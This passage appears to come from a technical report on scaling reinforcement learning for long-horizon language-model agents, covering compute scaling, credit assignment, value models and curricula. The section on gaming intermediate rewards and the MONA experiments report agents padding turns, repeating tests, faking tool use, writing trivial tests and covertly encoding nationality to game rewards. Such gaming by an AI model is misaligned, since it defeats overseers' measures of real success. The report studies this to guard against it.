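where $T$ is the number of updates and $D$ the maximum depth. (This $\gamma$ is not the one in the model of METR's time horizon.) The exponent $\gamma$ was 1.05 when the problems used only "if-then" rules. It was 1.67 with "and", 1.77 with "not" as well, and 2.60 in the richest logic, which also had "or" and "for all". Doubling the depth therefore doubled the number of updates in the simplest problems and multiplied it by six in the richest.

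Problems with more kinds of logical rules require the model to do more at each step. When the rules use only "if-then", the model learns to add one more link to a chain. If they also use "and", it has to establish several facts before it can apply a rule, and a mistake in any of them breaks the proof. The result suggests that longer tasks require much more training mainly when their steps depend on one another in complicated ways.

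The choice and order of training problems also mattered. On problems with "and", training only on the deepest ones gave an exponent of 2.36. Mixing all depths evenly reduced this to 1.70, and a curriculum that started with shallow problems reduced it to 1.33. In the richest logic, a curriculum reduced the exponent only from 2.60 to 2.30. The training algorithm made a smaller difference. On the problems with "and", ordinary GRPO had an exponent of 2.05, compared with 1.65 and 1.70 for two newer variants.

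A power law fitted these results better than exponential growth, which is encouraging for long tasks. However, the deepest training problems in the richest logic had only 14 steps, and most of the main results came from a single run at each depth. The problems were also unusually easy to explore, because a random guess is right a quarter of the time, whereas a software agent that guesses almost never completes a project.

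*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports that training with outcome rewards alone could use only about 0.2% of the model's attempts, compared with about 95% under the paper's own method. If longer tasks reduce the usable share, training can need more episodes even when the model learns as much from each usable one.

### A task ten times as long

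The table applies each result to a tenfold increase in length. The last column assumes that each episode also takes ten times as much computation.

| Evidence | Change in number of episodes | Change in total computation |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular theory, from 100 to 1,000 steps | At most 3.4 times | At most 34 times |
| Hilton's digit task | 0.1 to 1 times | 1 to 10 times |
| Logic with "if-then" only | 11 times | 110 times |
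| Logic with "and", using a curriculum | 21 times | 210 times |
| Logic with "and", deepest problems only | 230 times | 2,300 times |
| Richest logic, all depths mixed | 400 times | 4,000 times |

Wang and colleagues' results are the most relevant to language models, although a tenfold increase goes well beyond the depths they tested. The results suggest that longer tasks need more episodes, and that the number rises at least in proportion to length when the model learns the longer task from the same starting point. In the earlier relation between compute and time horizon, $k$ would then be between about 2 and 3.6.

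METR's trend is hard to reconcile with the upper end of that range. At the growth rates for compute and algorithms used earlier, task length would double every 7 months if $k$ were 2 and about every 13 months if $k$ were 3.6, whereas in METR's trend it doubles every 3.6 months. Reinforcement learning's rising share of compute could explain some of the difference. Proof depth may also be a poor proxy for human hours. Developers may not be training models on each new length from the same starting point either, since a model that has just learned two-hour tasks probably already succeeds at a fair share of four-hour tasks.

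That starting rate is the main variable these experiments don't control. Suppose a model gets each step right 98% of the time and a single mistake ruins the task. It completes 40% of 45-step tasks but only about one in 9,000 of 450-step tasks. To complete 40% of the longer tasks, it would need to get each step right 99.8% of the time. A longer task may need more episodes because successes are rare at first, because credit is harder to assign, or because the model has to become more accurate. Developers can avoid much of the initial shortage of successes by choosing tasks that the model sometimes completes, but this does not remove the other two problems.

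A larger experiment could separate these causes. A developer could take one capable model and build software tasks of 100, 300 and 1,000 turns that call for similar kinds of work. In one set of runs, the developer would choose tasks at each length so that the model initially completed 30% of them. In another, the model would start with the same accuracy per step at every length, so its initial success rate would fall as tasks got longer. Each run would use only outcome rewards and continue until the model completed 60% of new tasks at that length. The developer would record how many episodes each run took and repeat each run several times, because long-task training can be unstable.

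If the number of episodes stayed the same in the first set but rose in the second, rare successes would be the main problem. Developers could then keep $k$ near 1 by moving on to longer tasks only when the model was ready for them. If the number of episodes rose in proportion to task length in both sets, $k$ would be about 2 even with well-chosen tasks, and better credit assignment would matter more.

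The experiment would be expensive but feasible. At the earlier estimate of $0.028 per turn for a model with 64 billion weights, a 1,000-turn episode costs about $28, excluding attention and the environment. A run of 100 updates with 512 episodes each would cost about $1.4 million. If the longest tasks needed ten times as many episodes, a run would cost about $14 million. A leading AI company could afford that, but few university groups could.

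## Assigning credit within an episode and adding intermediate rewards

Suppose an agent has 60 turns to fix a bug, and at turn 3 it decides which of two modules contains the fault. If it picks the wrong one, it fails however well it works afterward. Out of eight attempts, six fail this way and two succeed. As in the earlier worked example, GRPO gives every turn of a successful attempt an advantage of +1.73 and every turn of a failed attempt an advantage of −0.58, even though 59 of the failed attempt's 60 turns were sound.

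Adding up the eight attempts corrects some of this. The right choice at turn 3 gets a total push of +3.46 and the wrong choice gets −3.46. But when the agent chooses at random between options that don't affect the result, such as which of two harmless files to read first, the pushes from the eight attempts rarely cancel completely. They typically leave about 1.4 in one direction or the other. Across 59 such choices, the combined noise is about 11, or three times the push on the choice at turn 3. Averaging over more groups helps, but the signal only becomes as large as the noise after about ten groups, or 80 episodes. With 600 turns and only one decisive choice, this takes about 100 groups.

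Zhang reports that agents in the RAGEN project fell into an "echo trap" under this kind of credit assignment, repeating the same safe actions.

Ideally, each turn's credit would be the change it made to the chance of success, as measured by a perfect value model. The chance starts at 25%, so turn 3 would get −0.25 or +0.75, and every other turn would get zero. Zhang's survey includes 56 methods for estimating these changes, published between January 2024 and July 2026. The methods assign credit to units ranging from single tokens to whole turns, and they differ most in where the estimate comes from.

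### Better baselines

The methods that need the least extra compute keep the single final reward and change only the baseline, the expected reward that training subtracts from it. GRPO subtracts the same average reward at every turn of an attempt. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works less well over many turns because success becomes more likely after a good search and less likely after a bad one. An average that reflects the chance of success at the start therefore fits later turns poorly, and the extra noise grows with the square of the mismatch. In the paper's experiment with search agents, allowing more turns could make the mismatch severe.

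Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, calculate a separate baseline for each position $t$ in the text:

$$B_t=\frac{\sum_i R_i W_{i,t}}{\sum_i W_{i,t}},\qquad W_{i,t}=\sum_{j\le t}\Big(1-2p_{i,j}+\sum_v \pi_{i,j}(v)^2\Big)$$

$R_i$ is the final reward of attempt $i$, $p_{i,j}$ is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote at position $j$, and $\pi_{i,j}(v)$ is the probability it gave to each possible token $v$. The term in brackets is near zero when $p_{i,j}$ is close to 1 and larger when the probability was spread over many tokens. $W$ therefore estimates how much noise an attempt has added to the update so far, and noisier attempts get more weight in the average. If the two successful attempts each have a $W$ of 30 at some position and the six failures each have 10, the baseline there is 0.5 instead of 0.25.

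This method needs no value model or extra attempts. On reasoning problems, some involving tools, training with four attempts per problem matched training with 32 and used over 65% fewer tokens. But the method reduces noise without locating mistakes. All attempts share the same baseline at a given position, and the baseline changes gradually from one position to the next, so the wrong choice at turn 3 and the sound action at turn 4 still get nearly the same advantage.

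### Comparing turns across attempts

When several attempts pass through the same situation, their results show which action worked better there. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this idea on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks with up to 50 steps. The method calculates an advantage $A^E$ for the whole attempt and an advantage $A^S$ that compares steps at which the agent saw the same observation. It then mixes them:

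$$A_t=(1-\lambda_t)A^{E}_t+\lambda_t A^{S}_t,\qquad \lambda_t=\min(0.5+0.25\,c_t,\ 1)$$

Here $c_t$ measures how improbable the agent's response was under its own policy, relative to the average response in that attempt. Improbable responses often mark real decisions, so they get more step-level credit.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 96.9% of the tasks. The best fixed mixture reached 93.1%, whole-attempt credit alone 85.9%, and step credit alone 84.6%. Shuffling the weights among the steps of each attempt lowered the result to 88.5%, so it matters which steps get which weight. The extra calculation took 0.09 seconds of a 372-second update. The main result comes from a single training run, at the checkpoint with the highest validation score, so it is probably somewhat too high.

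The same observation often recurs in a household simulation but rarely in a software project, where the files soon differ between attempts. When the method finds no match for a step, it compares that step with the rest of the task's attempts, which brings back much of the original problem of assigning credit within an episode.

Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, use a looser match for search agents. Whenever the agent summarises its history, it cites the turns that supplied important evidence. Two searches count as the same if they retrieved largely the same documents. Each turn's advantage is then

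$$A_t=w_t\,A$$

where $A$ is the attempt's advantage and $w_t$ is the turn's weight. In a successful attempt, a cited turn gets the most credit if at least two successes and no failures cited it, and no extra credit if a failure cited it too. In a failed attempt, a turn gets a larger penalty if at least two failures and no successes cited it.

On BrowseComp-Plus, this method beat the strongest alternative by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test had only 83 questions, so these gains amount to about seven and five questions. The weights never fall below 1, so the good turns in a failed attempt still receive the full penalty.

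### Restarting from a saved state

A more direct test of a decision is to go back and make a different one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, do this for software agents. They restore the project and the agent's history to the state before turn $t$, have the agent take a different action, and let it work on to the end. The turn's advantage is

$$A_t=R(\tau)-R(\tilde\tau_t)$$

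where $\tau$ is the original attempt and $\tilde\tau_t$ is the branch. In the bug-fix example, a branch from turn 3 of a failed attempt picks the other module and succeeds, so turn 3 gets 0 − 1 = −1. A branch from turn 20 still has the wrong module and fails again, so turn 20 gets zero. The method tests at most four turns per attempt, favouring file edits and turns where the model was uncertain. The remaining turns keep the shared advantage.

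With a 14-billion-parameter model, the restart method scored 41.7% on SWE-bench Verified, while GRPO scored 36.7% with the same hardware and time. The branches used 133 of the 321 GPU-hours. GRPO reached 36.4% after 23.5 hours and gained only 0.3 points in the next 17 hours. The restart method passed that level after 8,704 attempts, or about 15 hours at its average speed. Better credit assignment therefore seems to have both sped up training and raised the level at which it flattened out.

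Li and colleagues also checked whether the gain came merely from having more attempts to choose from. They tested a version that used the branches only to replace worse attempts with better ones. With a smaller budget, equal for all methods, this version scored 34.4%, compared with 33.3% for GRPO and 36.2% for the full method.

The method's advantage over GRPO depends on keeping the overhead of restarts low. In a single-run test, the method led by 2.8 points with the normal overhead for saving, restoring and replaying, led by 1.4 points with twice that overhead, and was slightly behind with four times as much. The training tasks also had to give the same result each time, which rules out much work on live websites.

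*SPROUT* (2026) saves the state of a software task at every turn. Background programs are forbidden, so everything that lasts from one turn to the next is on disk, and each save stores only the data that changed. The method branches when all the first attempts fail, which is when GRPO would have no learning signal. The model reads the failures and the grader's feedback, chooses where to restart, and writes the first new turn.

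Restarts become harder to use as episodes lengthen. A branch from turn 3 takes nearly as long as a whole attempt, and Li and colleagues' method can't select which turns to branch from until the original attempt has finished. With eight-hour episodes, this could nearly double the wait for each update. Four branches test one in 15 turns of a 60-turn episode, but only one in 250 turns of a 1,000-turn episode. Each branch is also a single noisy trial, since the agent may fail later for an unrelated reason.

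### Hindsight, and when credit is knowable

Hindsight methods avoid restarts by analysing episodes that have already finished. The simplest compares how often an action occurs in successful attempts with how often it occurs overall:

$$Q(s,a)=\frac{\rho^{h}(s,a)}{\rho(s,a)}$$

Here $\rho(s,a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\rho^{h}(s,a)$ counts only the cases that end in success. If 30 of 100 cases end in success, the action's value is 0.3.

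Jiang and colleagues point out that language agents almost never write exactly the same action twice in the same situation, so the ratio is 0 or 1 and adds no information to the final reward. Their method represents each situation and action as a vector that captures its meaning, and gives similar scores to actions with similar vectors. This reduced training noise on several multi-turn tasks. The scores were also enough to train an agent without the usual outcome-based advantage.

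Other methods estimate what would have happened without a particular step. SPRO, a method for mathematics that Zhang reviews, hides one step $i$ of a finished solution and re-estimates the chance of a correct answer:

$$c_i=P(\text{correct}\mid\text{full solution})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{solution without step }i)$$

The SPRO paper reports 3.4 times the training efficiency of GRPO. Agent tasks are harder to analyse this way because removing a file edit would change what every later tool call returned, and the model would have to predict those results.

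Zhang proves with a simple case that it is sometimes impossible to tell from the log which action is better. Suppose a server has either an old or a new version of a library, and the log doesn't show which. The agent happens to use command A whenever the version is old and command B whenever it is new, and it always succeeds. Perhaps A works on both versions and B only on the new one, or perhaps B works on both and A only on the old one. The logs would be identical in both cases, so no analysis of them could show which command is better.

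Restoring the same state and running both commands would settle it. Zhang shows that the average difference between such paired runs is an unbiased estimate of the effect of choosing one action over the other, for a given grader and way of continuing. The restored state has to include everything that affects the result, such as the server's library version, as well as the text of the conversation. Zhang treats the scores of critics and model judges as predictions, not causal measurements, until someone checks them against such restarts. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) combines the two approaches. When hindsight suggests a different action from the one the agent took in a matching situation, the method starts a branch with the suggested action.

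### Learned step scorers

A developer can also train a separate model to judge each step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical reward for step $t$:

$$r_t=\log q(z_t\text{ is correct}\mid x,z_{1:t})$$

where $x$ is the task, $z_{1:t}$ are the steps so far and $q$ is the scorer's estimated probability. Adding up these rewards can penalise length more than mistakes. If the scorer gives each of the 59 sound turns a 95% chance of being right and the mistake a 10% chance, the sound turns cost a total of 3.0 and the mistake costs 2.3. PURE, another method in Zhang's survey, uses the worst remaining step instead of the sum, so an agent can't make up for a bad step with many easy ones.

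In mathematics, a developer can get training data for a scorer by continuing a solution many times from each step and recording how often it ends correctly. For an agent, every continuation has to run the environment. AgentPRM uses bootstrapping instead and reports eight times the sample efficiency of labelling by repeated continuation.

In Li and colleagues' comparison on software tasks, adding a scorer that follows a rubric raised GRPO's result from 36.4% to 39.1% and used 24% more GPU time. Combining the scorer with restarts gave 44.9%, which suggests that the two kinds of credit contain different information. The scorer adds much less elapsed time than restarts because it can score turns without rerunning them.

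### Milestones and potential-based shaping

Developers can also write intermediate rewards by hand, such as a reward for reproducing a bug or passing some of the tests. Such rewards let GRPO compare attempts that all fail. If eight failed attempts pass between one and seven of ten tests, the better ones get a positive advantage. But an agent may find ways to collect intermediate rewards without finishing. If it earns 0.2 each time a failing test starts to pass, it can break and repair the same line ten times and earn 2, twice the reward for completing the task.

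Potential-based shaping prevents this. The developer gives every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that represents progress, and pays the agent for changes in it:

$$F_t=\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

(This is the version without discounting, in which later rewards count as much as earlier ones.) Breaking the line now costs 0.2 and repairing it earns 0.2, so the loop earns nothing. Over a whole episode, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

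$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}F_t=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

All attempts at a task start from the same state. If the developer also sets the potential of every final state to zero, the intermediate rewards in each attempt add up to the same total, $-\Phi(s_0)$. Adding the same amount to every attempt cannot change which policy has the highest expected reward, however badly the developer chose $\Phi$.

It follows that shaping has no effect on GRPO if training uses only each episode's total reward. It helps when training credits each turn with the rewards that come after it. For a turn that starts in state $s_t$, those rewards add up to

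$$R-\Phi(s_t)$$

so the potential acts as a baseline. If $\Phi(s_t)$ were the true chance of success, every turn after the mistake in the bug-fix example would get zero, as it should. A poor potential adds noise and can slow learning even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. *RLVP* (2026) finds that a dense potential helps only under certain conditions, including that the agent can actually reach the states that earn credit.

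Many practical rewards do not cancel in this way, because developers want to change what the agent does. Nong and colleagues wanted their search agent to keep searching when the first queries failed. They added a bonus for tool calls:

$$R_{\text{effort}}=\min(0.005\,N_{\text{tool}},\ 0.15)\times R_{\text{acc}}$$

$N_{\text{tool}}$ is the number of calls and $R_{\text{acc}}$ is the reward for the answer, up to 0.9. The bonus stops growing after 30 calls. An answer that scores zero gets no bonus, so the agent can't raise its reward by searching alone, but the bonus can still encourage unnecessary searches. If all 16 attempts at a question are fully correct and well formatted, their rewards differ only in the bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these small differences into full-sized advantages, and the update trains the agent to search more.

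### How agents gamed intermediate rewards

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent whose every turn was scored by a model judge for behaviour such as inspecting the video and reflecting on the work. These scores helped early in training, but after update 30 they kept rising while the reward for the finished video fell. The agent spent so many turns on inspection and reflection that 44.1% of attempts reached the length limit before finishing, compared with 0.3% under outcome rewards alone. Reducing the weight of the turn scores to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem.

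*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes another way an agent can exploit intermediate rewards. If a judge rewards repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, the agent can collect that reward by running the same test several times without changing anything. The developers added automatic checks for repeated and empty commands. These checks can only subtract reward, so the agent cannot earn anything by satisfying them. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) similarly uses checks on individual steps to reduce the credit that bad steps receive in successful attempts, while the outcome alone decides whether an attempt succeeded.

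Agents can also game outcome rewards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that an agent may call a search tool for show and then guess the answer. A grader that checks only the answer cannot detect this, so the review recommends checking individual tool calls. Intermediate checks can therefore prevent some shortcuts while creating others, and they are safest when a program can perform them and passing them earns little or no reward by itself.

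### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a different kind of step reward. Their concern is gaming that takes several steps, in which an early action makes a later reward easier to collect. Ordinary training encourages this because it credits each action with the rewards that follow it. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) chooses the action that maximises

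$$r^{I}(s_t,a_t)+r^{A}(s_t,a_t)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer, who may be a person or another model, has to judge the action without seeing what it led to.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they were thorough. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a hidden set of better tests. The MONA training method used the same two rewards but gave the test-writing step no credit for the code's later success. The model trained this way earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

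In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without naming the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, so that the same finances sounded worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA-trained model did not do this. When the researchers based the approval on what happened after a frozen model continued from the summary, the model gamed the reward again. MONA therefore can't use credit from restarts, because that credit depends on the same kind of result.

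In principle, MONA could save time on long tasks, because a step's reward doesn't depend on the end of the episode. But the agent can't learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which expert players at first took for a blunder. A long project may depend on early choices whose value is just as hard to see in advance. MONA also doesn't prevent gaming within a single step, such as writing code that hard-codes the expected answers. The experiments with language models had only two steps, and Farquhar and colleagues think current systems probably don't need the method.

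### Whether finer credit matters for long tasks

Much of the evidence for finer credit assignment comes from small models and short tasks. According to Zhang, researchers have evaluated these methods on episodes of 5 to 30 turns, while software agents routinely take 50 to 100. WebShop, a popular benchmark, often limits episodes to 15 steps. Li and colleagues' restart experiments allowed 50 turns, and Yin and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, but neither group tested episodes lasting hours.

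Zhang also audited how 42 of the papers reported their results. Forty compared their method with one that gives credit to whole episodes, but only 19 fully matched the model, data and compute budget. Half gave a number for the extra cost of their method. Only ten repeated the training, and 21 reported no measure of uncertainty. Many of the reported gains could therefore come partly from extra computation or a lucky run.

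Outcome rewards alone have also worked well. DeepSeek-R1 learned to solve hard mathematics problems from a reward for correct answers, although each attempt was a single long response rather than a series of tool calls. In Li and colleagues' software experiments at 50 turns, outcome rewards raised the 14-billion-parameter model from about 23% to 36.4%, and restarts added another five points, so most of the improvement came from outcome rewards.

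Zhang conjectures that finer credit becomes more valuable as episodes lengthen, but no study has measured this systematically. The trend matters more than the gain at any one length because it determines how fast compute grows with task length. If finer credit halved the compute needed at every length, the exponent $k$ relating compute to task length would not change. If it halved the compute at 100 turns and cut it by 90% at 1,000, $k$ would fall by 0.7.

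The experiment proposed earlier, with matched software tasks of 100, 300 and 1,000 turns, could measure this. At each length, the developer would train the same model with GRPO, with restarts and with a learned step scorer. All three runs would have the same budget for GPUs and environments, and the GRPO run would use its budget for extra attempts. The developer would record the compute and elapsed time each method took to reach 60% success on new tasks, and would use hidden tests to detect gaming. At 1,000 turns, restarts might need the least compute but take longer than a step scorer, which could then be the better choice for episodes that last hours.

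## Training on partial episodes and lengthening them gradually

Most of the credit-assignment methods above still need an episode to finish before the agent can learn from it. Developers can avoid some of that waiting by cutting episodes off and using a value model to predict the result, starting episodes partway through, or training on short episodes before long ones. These methods reduce the number of complete long episodes that training needs, but it still needs some.

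### Cutting an episode off

Bootstrapping means training on a value model's prediction in place of a reward that has not yet arrived. After one turn, the training target for the prediction $V(s_t)$ is

$$r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the turn, which is usually zero until the end, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Subtracting the current prediction gives the one-step error:

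$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the usual method in PPO, adds up these errors over the next $n$ turns with shrinking weights:

$$A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{n-1}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The setting $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The higher it is, the more training relies on what happens later rather than on the value model's next few predictions.

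Suppose a developer cuts off the 60-turn bug fix after three turns, with $\gamma=1$. The value model's estimates of the chance of success were 0.25 at the start, 0.30 after turn 1, 0.50 after turn 2 and 0.45 after turn 3, so the one-step errors are +0.05, +0.20 and −0.05. If $\lambda$ is 0, these errors are the advantages. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, turn 1 gets 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.81 × 0.05, or about 0.19, because it is also credited for leading to the useful second turn. The agent can learn from all three turns without running the other 57 or receiving a reward.

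When an episode runs to the end and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, the errors add up to the final reward minus the prediction. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) points out that this involves no bootstrapping. The value model then supplies only a baseline, so using one does not necessarily save time.

### OpenAI Five

The best-known success with training on partial episodes is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps. The training games ran at half speed and took up to two hours.

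At first, the developers waited for each game to finish before training on its data. By then the data could be thousands of gradient steps old, and updates from it were often useless or harmful. In the final system, each machine sent its data every 256 steps, which is 34 seconds of play or just over 1% of a game. A value model predicted the reward from the rest of the game. Cutting the data at 256 steps lost little because, with $\lambda$ at 0.95, GAE gives little weight to anything more than a few dozen steps ahead.

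The agent still learned to plan far beyond one segment. Berner and colleagues defined its planning horizon as the time per step divided by $1-\gamma$. They took an agent trained with a 3-minute horizon and continued training it with longer ones. Its win rate against the original agent kept rising through the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains diminished. Twelve minutes is about 21 segments, so the value model carried useful information across many segment boundaries.

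Splitting the data into segments reduced the delay before an update, but the machines still played out the games, so each game required as much computation as before. The agent also received rewards along the way for events such as collecting resources, which Berner and colleagues considered important for success. Predicting value is easier with frequent rewards than with a single pass or fail at the end of a software project. Each update used up to 3 million steps, equivalent to about 150 full games.

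### Value models for language-model agents

Developers of language models largely gave up value models because accurate ones were difficult and expensive to train, according to *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026). *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traced PPO's failure on long reasoning to a badly initialised value model and a reward signal that faded with distance. A language model's steps are usually tokens, and with GAE's $\lambda$ at 0.95, the final reward has almost no direct weight on a token 200 places earlier. Yuan and colleagues pretrained the value model and calculated GAE separately for it and for the policy.

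General Reasoning, Taylor and Taylor's company, wants to bring back value models for very long tasks. If an attempt takes weeks, the policy lag becomes too large and the GPUs sit idle until the attempt finishes. They propose using the value model's prediction to train before the attempt ends, and accept that errors in the prediction will bias the training.

By the earlier formula, with a lag of eight, learning from one-day segments instead of whole 30-day episodes would cut the minimum time for 1,000 updates from more than ten years to 125 days. But each project would still take 30 days to produce a final result, so only about four successive rounds could finish in that time. The value model would therefore have few recent results to learn from.

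The published evidence mostly concerns finished episodes. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 runs, 96 of them with language models. In the longest tasks, a 4-billion-parameter agent worked in a command line for up to 64 turns.

With 128 or 512 episodes per update, PPO beat GRPO by up to 5.9 percentage points. With 2,048, the methods tied, and GRPO used 18% to 29% less compute. In the strongest result for a value model, PPO with 128 episodes per update matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. This is encouraging for long tasks, where each episode takes a lot of compute and developers can run fewer of them. In a simple simulated control task, GRPO needed 4 episodes per update to overtake heavily bootstrapped PPO when episodes lasted 5 steps, and 65,536 when they lasted 200.

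However, the benefit came mainly from a better baseline. In the control tasks, PPO scored almost exactly the same with no bootstrapping as with a little, and with heavy bootstrapping it usually scored lower than GRPO once updates used enough episodes. The comparison on command-line tasks used one training run per setting, and the value model had access to the grading tests and the intended result, which the agent did not.

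Other agent projects have used value models in this limited way. *T1* (2026) trained a command-line agent with a value model as large as the policy, but set $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1, so it did not bootstrap. Hou and colleagues, whose method makes one attempt per task, found they had to pretrain their value model on much more data. *Li2SAO* (2026) reproduced the method without that pretraining. Its version beat GRPO on agent tasks but did worse than GRPO on single-turn reasoning, and it lagged well behind GRPO early in training.

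If developers cut episodes off early, the value model also has to be accurate far from the end of a task. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested this on simulated household and shopping tasks. They tried several actions from the same point in an episode, ran each to the end several times, and checked whether a standard PPO value model ranked the actions in the same order as the results. Its ranking got worse with distance from the end and was close to chance in the furthest third of situations.

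One remedy adds a second prediction, the probability that the task will succeed. Training uses changes in that probability as extra credit, but gives them no weight when the predictions are no better than always guessing the average success rate. Success rates rose by up to 4.1 points. Ignoring poor predictions limits the harm from a poor value model, but training then depends on the final reward, which an unfinished episode does not have.

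### Whether prediction errors accumulate

Seohong Park, a reinforcement learning researcher, argues in *Q-learning is not yet scalable* that bootstrapping has a more basic problem, which is that errors build up along the episode. Q-learning trains a model to predict the value of each action, using its own prediction one step later as the target, so an error in the later prediction becomes part of the earlier one. Park doubts that current versions of Q-learning can handle tasks with more than about 100 meaningful decisions.

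*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found large errors in one-step learning on a simple task with 512 states, and changing the training settings did not fix them. On simulated robot tasks of more than 1,000 steps, no standard method solved every task, even with 1,000 times the usual data. Of the remedies tried, only reducing the number of bootstrapping steps helped substantially across the tasks.

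Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show how the errors add up. For a fixed sequence of $H$ steps with a known final value, the error in the prediction at step $t$ is exactly

$$\epsilon_t=\sum_{j=t}^{H-1}e_j$$

where $e_j$ is the mismatch between the prediction at step $j$ and its one-step target. Suppose each mismatch is 0.001 over 1,000 steps. If they are random and independent, the first prediction will typically be wrong by about 0.03. If they all point the same way, it will be wrong by 1, the whole difference between failure and success.

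Looking several steps ahead before bootstrapping reduces the number of mismatches. But if the data came from a worse policy, the target includes that policy's mistakes. Xu and colleagues' method follows a recorded action only if its estimated value is at least as high as that of the best of several alternatives, and otherwise bootstraps immediately. The method outperformed fixed look-ahead on long simulated tasks, although most of its targets still covered only one or a few steps. The experiments did not involve language models.

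For language-model agents, the most relevant reply to Park's objection is in Park's own essay, which notes that methods such as PPO accumulate much less error because GAE can look many steps ahead, although this adds noise. A developer could cut a 1,000-turn episode into ten segments of 100 turns and set $\lambda$ to 1 within each. The first prediction would then depend on a chain of nine intermediate predictions instead of 999. Longer segments would reduce the error further but increase the wait for each update. Park's objection is therefore a strong reason not to bootstrap after every token or turn, but a weaker reason not to cut very long episodes into a few large pieces.

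### Starting partway through

A developer can also skip the beginning of an episode. The agent might start from a saved state, partway through a successful attempt, or close to the goal. In the last case, the developer moves the starting point backwards as the agent improves. Florensa and colleagues proposed this "reverse curriculum" for robots in 2017. Simulated robots trained this way learned navigation and manipulation tasks that they could not learn with standard training.

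Suppose a task has ten stages, the agent gets each one right half the time, and it cannot repair a mistake. It succeeds once in 1,024 attempts if it starts from the beginning, but once in four if it starts after stage 8. Once it gets each of the last two stages right 95% of the time, the developer moves the start back by one stage, and repeats this as the agent masters each added stage. When the agent starts at stage 1, it has already practised the other nine stages, so it succeeds in about 32% of attempts.

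The saving per episode is modest. If training uses the same number of episodes at each length, from the last two stages up to all ten, the average episode covers six stages. Most of the benefit comes from having enough successes to learn from.

The developer must be able to restore the environment to the chosen starting point. The restart experiments described earlier, which measured credit for individual turns, show that this is practical for some software tasks. A laboratory experiment may need fresh samples prepared to the same stage.

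The developer also needs a source of intermediate states. If the agent already completes a task occasionally, the developer can take states from its successful attempts. Harder tasks require states from a person's work or a stronger model's. The developer can also start with a finished software project, remove its last feature and ask the agent to restore it, then remove progressively more.

States taken from good work may contain too few mistakes, though. An agent that always starts with a sensible design gets no practice at choosing one or at recovering from its own bad choice. Starting from a mixture of successful and failed attempts would help it learn to recover, but it can learn to make the opening decisions only from episodes that include them.

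### Starting with short episodes

A curriculum over length begins with short tasks or tight turn limits and relaxes them later. Short tasks help because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If the agent succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that a group of 16 contains a success is

$$1-0.99^{16}\approx 0.15$$

The developer then pays for about 108 attempts for each group that contains a success. On easier tasks with a 10% success rate, 81% of groups contain one, so the number falls to about 20. If those tasks are also a fifth as long, each group with a success costs about 1/27 as much.

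A turn limit is meant to save compute by ending long attempts that are already unlikely to succeed. It does not make the task easier, and it can stop an attempt that would have succeeded. ScalingInter-RL, which Xi and colleagues introduced in 2025, raises the limit steadily during training. They reported that training with a large limit from the start quickly collapsed.

*Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compared several schedules for training models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. It used AppWorld, where an agent works across simulated phone and web applications, and BFCL, which tests the use of software functions. The table gives average success rates in percent.

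| Turn limit in training | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 throughout | 21.5 | 56.6 | 66.9 | 68.8 |
| 50 throughout | 31.1 | 65.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| ScalingInter-RL, from 10 to 50 | 36.2 | 67.5 | 69.1 | 70.2 |
| Elastic Horizon | 39.5 | 77.9 | 71.6 | 73.6 |

ScalingInter-RL beat a fixed limit of 50 turns in all four comparisons, by about 2 to 9 points. But another schedule, which rose from 15 to 50 turns in stages, did worse than the fixed limit in two of the four. Whether raising the limit helps therefore depends partly on the timing.

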